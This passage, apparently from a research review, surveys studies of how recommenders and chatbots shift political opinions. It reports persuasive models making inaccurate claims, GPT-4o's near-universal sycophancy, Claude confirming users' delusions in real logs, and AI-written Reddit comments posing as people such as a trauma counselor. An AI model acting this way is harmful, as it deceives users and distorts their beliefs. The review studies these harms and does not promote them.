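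Results from bots also depend on details of their design. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated audits from several years earlier. One earlier audit had found that following an account affected recommendations most, but in the repeat, watching a video did. Using a different measure of personalization could change the conclusion entirely, and data requested from TikTok suggested that its recommender sometimes ignored the bots' likes and follows. In a pilot for *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026), watching partisan videos wasn't enough to make the feed political, although it had been in Ibrahim and colleagues' study.

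More lifelike bots may help. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaAct*, trained simulated users on records of real people's behavior and found that these simulated users saw a narrower range of videos as they used short-video feeds. But a bot has no beliefs for the videos to change, even if it imitates a person's clicks perfectly.

### Real viewers on an imitation of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested recommendations on people instead. They built a site resembling YouTube, stocked it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments.

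In the first three, participants answered questions about the policy and came back about a week later to watch a video on it. They then chose what to watch next from four recommendations, and could repeat this until they had watched five videos. The site randomly gave each person either balanced menus, with two videos from each side, or slanted menus, with three videos on the same side as the one just watched and one on the opposing side. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from a randomly chosen side.

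Slanted menus raised the share of liberal videos among liberals' choices by 6 percentage points and lowered it among conservatives' choices by 12. People's own tastes mattered too, since liberals and conservatives chose videos from their own side 4 to 5 points more often than if they had picked at random. On this site, the menu affected viewing at least as much as taste did. But people could choose only among four videos on a single subject, and they couldn't search for others.

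The researchers measured policy attitudes on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative). Most effects of the slanted menus were indistinguishable from zero. The two exceptions were in the third experiment, on the minimum wage. Slanted menus moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. Neither effect appeared in the second experiment, which covered the same subject with different participants.

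The smallest effect the researchers had an 80% chance of detecting was between 0.02 and 0.04, depending on the experiment. If 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question, the shift would be 0.04.

The fourth experiment showed people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage instead of letting them choose what to watch. It made no detectable difference whether the videos became more extreme or stayed equally extreme. But the videos' political slant, liberal or conservative, did affect moderates' attitudes, so the videos could persuade people.

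### Half a video more

The slanted menus were milder than they sound because they matched the last video rather than the viewer's politics, so a single choice from the other side reversed the slant of the next menu. A viewer who started with a video from her own side and then picked at random would choose a like-minded video 75% of the time at first, then 62.5%, 56% and 53%. The average is 62%, about 12 points higher than the 50% for balanced menus.

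Over four choices, a 12-point difference means that conservatives with slanted menus watched about half a video more from their own side than those with balanced menus. Liberals watched about a quarter of a video more. If the menus worked only through these extra videos, even an effect of 0.02 among conservatives would require each extra video to move attitudes by about 0.04. The experiments can rule out large effects of a slanted menu in one sitting, but they provide much less evidence about a feed that replaces most of what someone watches.

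Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. Liu and colleagues defend this length by noting that the median exposure was 101 seconds in a decade of comparable experiments in the same journal, many of which found strong effects. This is a fair answer to the objection that 23 minutes is too short to change someone's mind, but it doesn't address small effects that add up over many sessions. These experiments would almost certainly miss a shift of 0.002 per session, yet 50 such sessions would shift attitudes by 0.1 if none of the effect faded.

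Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such long-term effects, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They also cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news without detectably changing their attitudes.

| Design | Source of recommendations | Who or what chooses | What researchers measure |
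|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual bots | YouTube, personalized to a copied history | A real person's record or a fixed rule | Leaning of videos watched |
| TikTok audits | TikTok, personalized to a trained account | A script or a language model | Leaning or topic of videos shown |
| YouTube-like site | Altered YouTube suggestions, not personalized | Real people | Videos chosen and attitudes |

Studies with bots can estimate how much a recommender changes viewing, and studies with people can estimate how much viewing changes beliefs. Multiplying the two estimates can misstate the recommender's effect on beliefs if the people whose viewing changes most are not the people who are easiest to persuade, as seemed to be the case in the experiment with X's two tabs.

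Suppose a recommender raises partisan viewing by 20 percentage points among half of all users, but those users' opinions are already fixed. The other half would move by 0.1 on the attitude scale if their viewing went from entirely nonpartisan to entirely partisan, but the recommender doesn't change what they watch. Across all users, average partisan viewing rises by 10 points and average responsiveness is 0.05. Multiplying these averages predicts a shift of 0.005, even though the recommender changes no one's opinions.

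## Chatbot persuasion trials: what they randomize and what they find

To change what people see in a feed, researchers need the platform's cooperation, a browser extension or an imitation site. Chatbots are easier to experiment with, because anyone with access to a model can tell it what to argue. Most trials of chatbot persuasion follow the same steps:

1. Researchers pay members of an online panel to take part.
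2. Participants rate how much they agree with a political statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100.
3. Software randomly assigns each person either to chat with a model that argues for one side or to a comparison condition, such as a chat about travel.
4. Participants rate the statement again.

The researchers then compare the two groups' second ratings, usually after adjusting for the first. This estimates the average of

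Yᵢ(chat that argues for the statement) − Yᵢ(neutral chat)

Participants are assigned to chats at random, so self-selection can't explain a difference between the groups. Their messages still influence the chatbot's replies, but that influence is part of the effect rather than a rival explanation for it.

The comparison group matters even though everyone answers twice, because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. If people who start at 20 would drift to 25 without a persuasive chat and reach 34 with one, the chat moved them by 9 points rather than the full 14-point change.

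Researchers also control several things that users normally decide. They choose the topic, set a minimum number of messages, pay people to take part and usually instruct the model to persuade. The trials therefore measure how such a conversation affects the people who have it, but not whether anyone would choose to have it.

### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 707 political issues in three experiments with British adults. The paper reported 76,977 participants, a figure that a 2026 correction revised. The persuasive chats lasted nine minutes on average, and in the average condition they moved people 9.4 points toward the model's side. A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a chat with the same model moved people 3.6 points more than that.

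The researchers also compared several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 points |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 points |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (commercial models) | 0.6 points |
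| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.3 points |
| Information about the user | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference between them presumably comes from post-training, the training that shapes a model's behavior after it has learned from large amounts of text. The second model had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's mind most. Adding it raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, according to the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues. The small model was then at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o, which is far larger.

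The first row is less certain than the others because large models may differ from small ones in ways other than size, and randomly assigning people to models doesn't remove those differences. The researchers reduced this problem by giving a set of open models identical post-training, and they found a similar gain of 1.8 points.

The small gain from personalization counts against the fear that chatbots persuade mainly by exploiting personal data. But the comparison models could still respond to whatever people typed, so the 0.4 points are the added benefit of having further information, such as a person's age, party or reasons for an opinion.

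### Facts, true and false

Telling models to use facts made them more persuasive than telling them to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values, but it also made some models less accurate. The newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. Across all the experiments, 81% of claims were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points if they disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

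This doesn't mean that false claims persuade better than true ones, since models that make more claims may simply make more mistakes. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. That test was weak because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

Checking each claim also misses some ways of misleading people. David Rand, a senior author of the study, says in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". For example, a chatbot could correctly describe every benefit of a policy without mentioning its cost.

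### Candidates and campaign ads

People probably have firmer opinions about presidential candidates than about most of those 707 issues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in the United States, Canada and Poland. More than 2,000 people took part in the US trial. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. About a third of the US shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. In all three countries, chatbots moved people toward the candidate they had liked less, according to Science News's *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

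A Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on the 100-point scale still prefers Trump, so a shift of 3.9 points does not mean that 3.9% of votes changed. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia press release, 2025), so the effect could differ in an actual campaign.

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared chatbots with campaign ads in two experiments with a total of 19,145 people. In the first, some participants chatted with a model that argued for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, while others watched a video ad on the same side. The chats raised support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points, and the ad raised it by 13.5. Chats arguing against a higher minimum wage had an effect of 13.6 points, compared with 5.9 for an ad. This second comparison is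 weaker because a technical fault replaced the ad with a blank page, so the researchers adapted the ad's figure from an earlier study.

These numbers measure how many people switched to support, so they aren't comparable with average shifts on a 100-point scale. They also don't show that the models had better arguments than the ads, because the ads lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while the median chat had seven turns and included 614 words from the chatbot.

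In the second experiment, the effects on minimum-wage opinions ranged from 10.7 points for Grok 4 to 16.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. The gap between Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the order of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 could easily be.

Chen and colleagues also tested the 2025 trials' instruction to use facts, word for word. It did not make the models more persuasive overall. Pooled across the two issues, it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0, and GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in the first experiment. Claude and Grok seemed to become slightly more persuasive. An instruction that makes one model more persuasive may therefore not work for its successor or for a competitor's model.

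To find out why, Chen and colleagues had a language model rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten strategies. People changed their minds most in conversations where the chatbot urged them to act, for instance by calling their representative, and least where it rebutted what they said. But Chen and colleagues didn't randomize the strategies, so they treat these results as associations only. A person's openness to the argument could affect both which strategy the chatbot used and how much the person's mind changed, because a chatbot can more easily suggest a phone call to someone who is already being persuaded and has more to rebut when someone resists.

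### Against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with people who had strong reasons to win. In four experiments, 6,923 participants had 18,978 text conversations with an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. In most groups, the best human persuader won £1,000.

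| Human persuaders | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary panel members | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About 8 hours of paid research on topics they had chosen | 8.3 points |
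| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, partly spent practicing against the AI | 9.7 points |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points, 4 to 8 points more than the human groups did. No individual's estimated effect exceeded the AI average.

The AI also wrote longer replies in less time, averaging 294 words in less than a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The limit changed length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered. The format also suited AI, because everyone had to type, the site blocked pasting, and the human persuaders couldn't use their voice, their face or an existing relationship.

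The researchers attribute AI's advantage to the larger number of factual claims it makes. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. The limit on AI cut its claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Another of their results fits this explanation less well. Coached debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from roughly three claims to between four and five. The limited AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. Claims may still matter, but the debaters' claims seem to have been more persuasive individually, perhaps because they chose better arguments or left out weak ones.

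In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased donations by 6.6 pence per person, and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. This shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they tell researchers, at least when very little money is at stake.

### Months later

The researchers recontacted the participants in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments answered the policy questions again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable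 effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister this follow-up, and many participants didn't return, though return rates were similar for AI and human conversations. The remaining effect makes it less likely that people had only been saying what the researchers wanted to hear. But citing the immediate effect as a lasting change in opinion would overstate that change about sevenfold.

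Most of the effect seems to wear off quickly, while a small part lasts much longer. In the 2025 trials, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. If the effect kept shrinking by 60% a month, only 1% would remain after five months, but about 15% remained after a median of ten months. This comparison is rough because the one-month and ten-month figures come from different models and participants. None of these trials shows whether a second or tenth conversation would renew the effect, add to it or do nothing.

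### When nobody tells the model to persuade

People rarely ask a chatbot to change their minds, so trials that don't tell the chatbot to persuade are closer to ordinary use. In *The AI's Poker Face* by Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), 616 people in Britain rated on a scale from 0 to 10 whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, while a comparison group recorded their own views.

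The researchers gave the model one of two opposing positions on feminism or no position. When told to hold that feminism had not gone far enough, the model moved people 0.96 points toward that view. When told to hold the opposite, it moved them 0.38 points the other way. With no assigned position, it still moved them 0.37 points toward "not far enough" (p = 0.011), or about 4 points on a 100-point scale.

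The last result may have occurred because the model leans that way, because the arguments on that side are more familiar, or because people felt some pressure to give the more acceptable answer. The study covers one model and one topic.

Frantzi and colleagues also checked for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or avoid challenging them. They found it in 98% of the conversations where the model had no position. Sycophancy was associated with a more pleasant experience but not with a larger change of opinion. This is weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't persuade, because the researchers didn't randomize it and very few conversations were free of it.

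### When a shift counts as harm

A shift in opinion after a chat shows influence, but not necessarily harm. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) lists three common worries about AI's influence: it might favor one political side, have little to do with the truth, or bypass people's own reasoning. The paper compares AI's influence with a process many people consider fair, so that it can be judged without first agreeing on the right opinions.

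That process is the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced background material, let them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts, and then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American polls, on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and chatbots. They had 4,088 Americans discuss these proposals, or an unrelated topic, with one of six models, which they instructed to act as discussion partners.

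Proposals that gained more support in the polls also tended to gain more in the chats (p = 0.02 for the proposals on US politics and 0.01 for those on chatbots). The comparison group, which had chatted about travel, showed no such pattern. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though users rated them quite differently.

But the average gap between Democrats and Republicans on a 10-point scale shrank by 0.31 points in the polls and grew by a statistically insignificant 0.03 in the chats. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that chatbots may tell people what they want to hear more often than political opponents do. Meeting opponents may also have an effect that reading their arguments doesn't.

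The correlation is reassuring, but a chatbot's effects could correlate highly with a poll's and the chatbot could still influence people badly. Suppose a poll raises support for three proposals by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 points, and a chatbot lowers support for the same proposals by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The correlation is perfect, although every shift is in the opposite direction. A test must also compare the size and direction of each change. Even then, a chatbot might reach the same result as a poll by worse means, or do better than the poll, for instance by supplying a fact that the organizers left out. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and advise against training models to match the polls.

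The standard doesn't replace a check on accuracy, which people have difficulty doing themselves. In the 2026 trials, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). However, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that ordinary political advocacy is often selective or misleading too.

### Warnings about bias

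In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) warned some participants before the chat that models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warnings cut the change in opinion by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 59%). Telling people which side the model would take didn't detectably add to the effect. The warnings had no significant effect on general trust in AI.

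*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested a more partisan warning. ChatGPT tried to correct economic misconceptions, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, among 2,144 Americans. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favored sources from the party they opposed, and saw a photo of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. This warning reduced persuasion by 28% (16% to 40%). Among people who got no warning, 34% abandoned the misconception entirely, compared with 22% of those who got the partisan warning. Warned participants wrote more and argued more, so they don't seem to have simply stopped paying attention.

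Both percentages refer to the change from the first rating to the second. Some of that change would probably have happened without persuasion, as in the earlier example of people drifting from 20 to 25, so the warnings may have blocked a larger share of the actual persuasion. Whether the warnings help people depends on what the chatbot argues for. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot argued for the view most economists hold, and the warning left more people with their misconceptions.

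The results also suggest that trials may underestimate hidden persuasion. Participants in Lin and colleagues' trials knew what the chatbot was trying to do, which may have made them more resistant than people who don't suspect anything.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers tested hidden persuasion by posting AI-written comments from more than 30 accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) later analyzed 1,532 of these comments. For each post, models wrote 16 possible replies, another model chose the best, and the account published it after a random delay. Some replies used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had guessed from earlier posts. Others came from a model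 trained on comments that had previously succeeded on the forum.

The experiment was more realistic than a paid trial because people picked their own topics, could ignore the comments, saw rival arguments from other users and didn't know they were talking to a machine. But they had chosen a forum for people willing to reconsider their views, so the results may not apply to people who haven't asked for a debate.

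The outcome was also much cruder than a rating before and after a chat. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. A delta shows that someone publicly credited a comment with changing her mind, but not by how much or for how long. People who change their minds silently award no delta, and users may award one partly for politeness or effort. All three of the experiment's conditions used AI-written comments, so a comparison with human commenters' deltas would not be randomized. Human commenters choose which posts to answer, and they may choose the people they expect to persuade. Outsiders also can't compare the three conditions with each other, because the released comments aren't labeled by condition.

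The experiment had already ended when the researchers told the forum's moderators about it on March 17, 2025, according to the timeline in Jaidka and Ahmed's paper, although Jaidka and Ahmed describe it in their abstract as halted after an ethical backlash. The backlash instead stopped the publication of the results. The moderators made the experiment public on April 26, and users objected that nobody had consented to it, that a model had profiled them, and that the accounts had invented identities. In about 43% of the comments, the accounts claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a trauma counselor. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". Reddit banned the accounts, the preprint was taken down, and the lead researcher received a formal warning.

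Facebook's experiment on emotional posts had drawn similar objections a decade earlier. But researchers can sometimes hide the AI and still get consent. In the trials against debaters and canvassers, everyone gave informed consent to take part, but Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell them whether their partner was a person or a machine.

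## Everyday chatbot use: who chooses to talk and what logs can show

Ordinary chatbot users make most of the choices that researchers made for people in the persuasion trials. They choose whether to raise a subject and which chatbot to ask, and their wording affects the answer. Someone who asks why a new tax is unfair will probably read more about its unfairness than someone who asks what the tax would pay for.

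Both kinds of selection make users and chatbots agree. Suppose a woman rates her support for the tax at 70 out of 100, asks a chatbot about it, reads an answer in favor and rates it at 70 again. If she would have stayed at 70 anyway, the chatbot had no effect. But if she would otherwise have asked her skeptical brother and dropped to 62, the chatbot raised her support by 8 points, even though her rating never moved. The conversation log is identical in both cases.

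*AI Pandering* (2026) audits ChatGPT and Grok using language models that adopt different political personas, to measure how much users influence the answers. Like the bots that watched YouTube and TikTok, these simulated users have no beliefs to change.

### The Financial Times and its simulated users

A widely discussed newspaper analysis tried to get from chatbots' answers to public opinion. On March 28, 2026, the Financial Times published John Burn-Murdoch's article "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite". Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) identifies its data as the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans' political views. James Rosen-Birch, an organizational scientist who criticized the article in UnHerd (2026), describes the procedure as follows:

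1. Burn-Murdoch created simulated users, each of them a language model. He gave half of them opinions based on the survey data.
2. The simulated users discussed political subjects with each of the leading chatbots.
3. He calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average, with 80% of the weight on the user's original position and 20% on the chatbot's response.

*Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, quotes the main results. All the chatbots moved users away from the most extreme positions. Grok moved them toward the center-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek moved them toward the center-left.

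The third step largely guarantees this kind of result. If two users start at 10 and 90 on a 100-point scale and a chatbot answers 50 to both, the formula moves them to 18 and 82, so the gap shrinks from 80 points to 64. If the chatbot instead mostly tells people what they want to hear, answering 20 to the first user and 80 to the second, they move to 12 and 88, and the gap still shrinks, to 76. Under this formula, any chatbot whose answers are less extreme than its users' opinions will seem to moderate them. The analysis is therefore evidence about what chatbots answer, but it did not measure anyone's beliefs after a conversation.

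Burn-Murdoch based the 20% on Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 trials, and Rosen-Birch objects that those trials don't support it. The number is not absurd, since the average shift in the trials was 9.4 points, which takes someone who starts at 50 about a fifth of the way to 100. But researchers had told most of the models in the trials to persuade, and most of the effect of such conversations seems to fade within months. Rosen-Birch also says the analysis ignores sycophancy. This seems only partly fair, because the simulated users had been assigned opinions, and a chatbot that flattered them would have given answers closer to those opinions. Nobody knows whether chatbots flatter simulated users as much as they flatter real people.

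After an exchange with Burn-Murdoch on Bluesky, From Arse to Elbow concluded that the survey data accentuated differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. This is one participant's account of an online argument, but if it is right, some of the apparent moderation of extremists was a shift among ordinary Democrats. The blogger also wonders why the chatbots didn't bring opinions closer together. The formula is enough to explain this, since even a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer can shrink the differences between users by only a fifth.

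The simulated users also talked to every chatbot, whereas real people pick one. Suppose a user at 45 picks a chatbot that answers 40, and a user at 55 picks one that answers 60. By the same formula, they move to 44 and 56, and the gap grows from 10 points to 12. Two chatbots that each moderate extremists could therefore push moderates apart. Some such sorting already seems to happen. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* cites preliminary evidence that Republicans on X tend to choose Grok over Perplexity, a more neutral chatbot, when they want a claim checked.

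### A week of real conversations

Logs of real conversations avoid the problems of simulated users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. Anthropic, which makes Claude, conducted the study with outside collaborators.

It looked for what it calls situational disempowerment, the extent to which a conversation leads people to hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgments that aren't truly their own, or act against their values. Transcripts rarely show what someone values or does afterwards, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to a visit to a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates a potential for harm whether or not any harm occurs.

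A small Claude model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Failing to correct a mistaken statistic counted as mild potential to distort reality, and confirming a delusion counted as severe.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe vulnerability in the user | about 1 in 300 |
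| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076%, or 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018%, or 1 in 5,600 |

About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

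In conversations that could distort a user's view of reality, users typically asked Claude to confirm something they already suspected, Claude did, and they built on it. Claude seldom invented the false belief. Some users described ordinary events such as technical glitches as proof that someone was spying on them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". The distortion grew over the course of most of these conversations.

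That pattern is alarming, but it doesn't show how much Claude contributed. A man who thinks his colleagues are spying on him may grow more certain over an evening whether or not he talks to a chatbot. The log doesn't show how certain he would have become if the chatbot had disagreed or if he had talked to nobody. The same limit applies to conversations in which users showed signs of adopting a belief, such as saying "you've opened my eyes" or reporting that they had confronted people. Such remarks are better evidence of influence than agreement alone, but they are still users' own accounts of why they changed their minds. The case for influence is stronger when users sent messages Claude had written and then regretted it, because at least the wording came from Claude, though some of these users might have written something just as regrettable themselves.

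Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual disempowerment are probably too low, because people who come to regret something rarely return to tell the chatbot. But errors by the model that rated the conversations could make the figures too high. Its ratings were within one level of human ratings more than 95% of the time, which is a lenient test on a four-level scale. If it wrongly flagged an adopted belief in one of every 5,000 conversations, 300 of the roughly 720 cases it flagged would be false.

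The researchers also examined conversations that users had rated. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average, and they became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to any particular model, partly because the mix of people giving feedback may have changed. The approval is worrying because companies use such ratings to train models, which could teach a model to confirm whatever users believe. But the approval isn't evidence of persuasion, since people may enjoy hearing their own opinions.

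### Letting some people choose

An experiment can let some people choose whether to talk to a chatbot. For example, researchers could randomly divide people into three groups. One group has to discuss a policy with a chatbot, another isn't allowed to, and the third can decide. Everyone then rates the policy from 0 to 100.

| Group | Average support |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the chat | 54.0 |
| Assigned to no chat | 50.0 |
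| Free to choose | 52.8 |
| The 40% of this group who chose the chat | 66.0 |
| The 60% of this group who declined | 44.0 |

Among people who could choose, those who chatted are 22 points more supportive than those who didn't. To find out how much of this is the chatbot's doing, we can use the same division as for the chatbot outage, comparing the whole group that could choose with the group that had no chat. The effect on the people who would choose to chat is

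(average when free to choose − average with no chat) / share who choose the chat

which is (52.8 − 50) / 0.4, or 7 points. The other 15 points of the gap were there before anyone typed a word. By the same reasoning, the chat would move people who declined it by (54 − 52.8) / 0.6, or 2 points. An ordinary trial would compare the two assigned groups and report an effect of 4 points, which is right for neither kind of person. The calculation assumes that a chat has the same effect whether people choose it or have to take part.

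The formula no longer works with three or more options, because the group that can choose then contains several kinds of choosers. In *Persuading the enemy*, De Benedictis-Kessner, Berinsky and colleagues (2019) solved this by first asking 7,298 Americans whether they would pick an article from Fox News, MSNBC or the Food Network. The Fox article opposed legalizing marijuana, the MSNBC article supported it, and the Food Network article was about grocery shopping. After some unrelated questions, a random half chose an article to read and the other half got one at random.

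Among those who could choose, Fox readers' opinions were 0.16 more conservative than MSNBC readers' on a scale from 0 to 1. In the half who could not choose, reading Fox instead of MSNBC made people who preferred Fox about 0.035 more conservative. In the first section's formula, that effect accounts for about 0.035 of the gap, and the remaining 0.125 or so is the difference there would have been if both audiences had read MSNBC. Self-selection therefore made up roughly four-fifths of the gap. The article moved people who preferred the Food Network by about 0.04, so it could also persuade many people who would not have picked it.

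These estimates depend on people's stated preferences, but some people actually choose something else. Researchers can allow for this by calculating a range of possible effects. In a simplified example, suppose that assigning a chatbot to people who say they would choose it moves them by 5 points on average, but 10% of them wouldn't really choose it. If the effect on that 10% could be anything from −100 to 100 points, the effect on the true choosers could be anywhere from about −6 to 17. If we assume instead that the effects on the two groups differ by at most 20 points, the range narrows to between 3 and 7. The range includes zero only if we allow a difference of at least 50 points. Similarly, De Benedictis-Kessner and colleagues first calculate the widest possible range, then limit how misleading people's stated and actual choices can be, and look for the limit at which the direction of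 the effect becomes uncertain.

Reading one article is still very different from using a chatbot for months. In *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025), much of the same team ran experiments over two or three waves and found that the effect of a short article or video could last up to a week. They also wanted to know whether a second article added to the effect of the first, but concluded that detecting this would require an unrealistic number of participants. Their own first wave had 7,393. Studies of repeated conversations with chatbots may face the same difficulty.

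### Choosing a slanted fact-checker

No study appears to have randomly assigned people to either choose a political chatbot or be given one, but *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* comes close. The researchers built a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot from GPT-5.1 by changing its instructions and the news outlets it could search. In one experiment, 412 people used both chatbots in random order, each for four headlines. In the other, 293 people picked one chatbot, mostly the one that matched their politics, and used it for all eight headlines.

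| Chatbot's verdict | Change in trust when people used both | Change in trust when people chose one |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, called true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, called false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, called false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, called true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The figures are changes on a five-point scale of trust in the headline. People followed the chatbot's verdict even when it was wrong, and the chatbot's political leaning made little difference. In the first experiment, trust in true headlines rose less when both the headline and the chatbot were politically distant from the user.

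Three of the four changes were slightly larger when people chose their chatbot. This may be because people trust a source they picked, but the two experiments recruited participants separately, so the two groups may also have differed. The researchers could have avoided this problem by randomly assigning who got to choose. With only two chatbots, they wouldn't have needed to ask about preferences. The outcome is also narrow, since people can trust a headline more without changing their politics.

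People's choice of chatbot affected how accurate their information was. Depending on the experiment, the right-leaning chatbot correctly labeled 80% to 86% of true headlines, and the left-leaning one 88% to 91%. People mostly followed the chatbot's verdict, so those who chose the right-leaning one wrongly doubted true news somewhat more often.

### Tiny experiments inside the logs

A company with millions of conversations may not need to recruit participants. Chatbots and many recommenders pick what to show partly at random, so the same message can get different replies. Athey and colleagues point out that each exchange is therefore a tiny experiment on one person. Ordinary logs are not enough to analyze that experiment because they record only the reply the user saw. The company would also have to record at least one reply the user could have seen, and how likely that reply was compared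 with the one shown. Athey and colleagues call such records logged counterfactual exposures.

Suppose we want to know whether users hold on to an opinion more firmly when a chatbot agrees with it. Ian states an opinion. The system prepares two replies, one that agrees with him and one that doesn't, and shows the agreeing one with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Let Y be 1 if Ian repeats his opinion later in the conversation and 0 if he doesn't. The estimated effect of an agreeing reply is the average, over all exchanges in which one reply agrees and the other doesn't, of

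S × Y / P

Here S is +1 if the user saw the agreeing reply and −1 if he saw the other one. P is the probability of the reply he saw.

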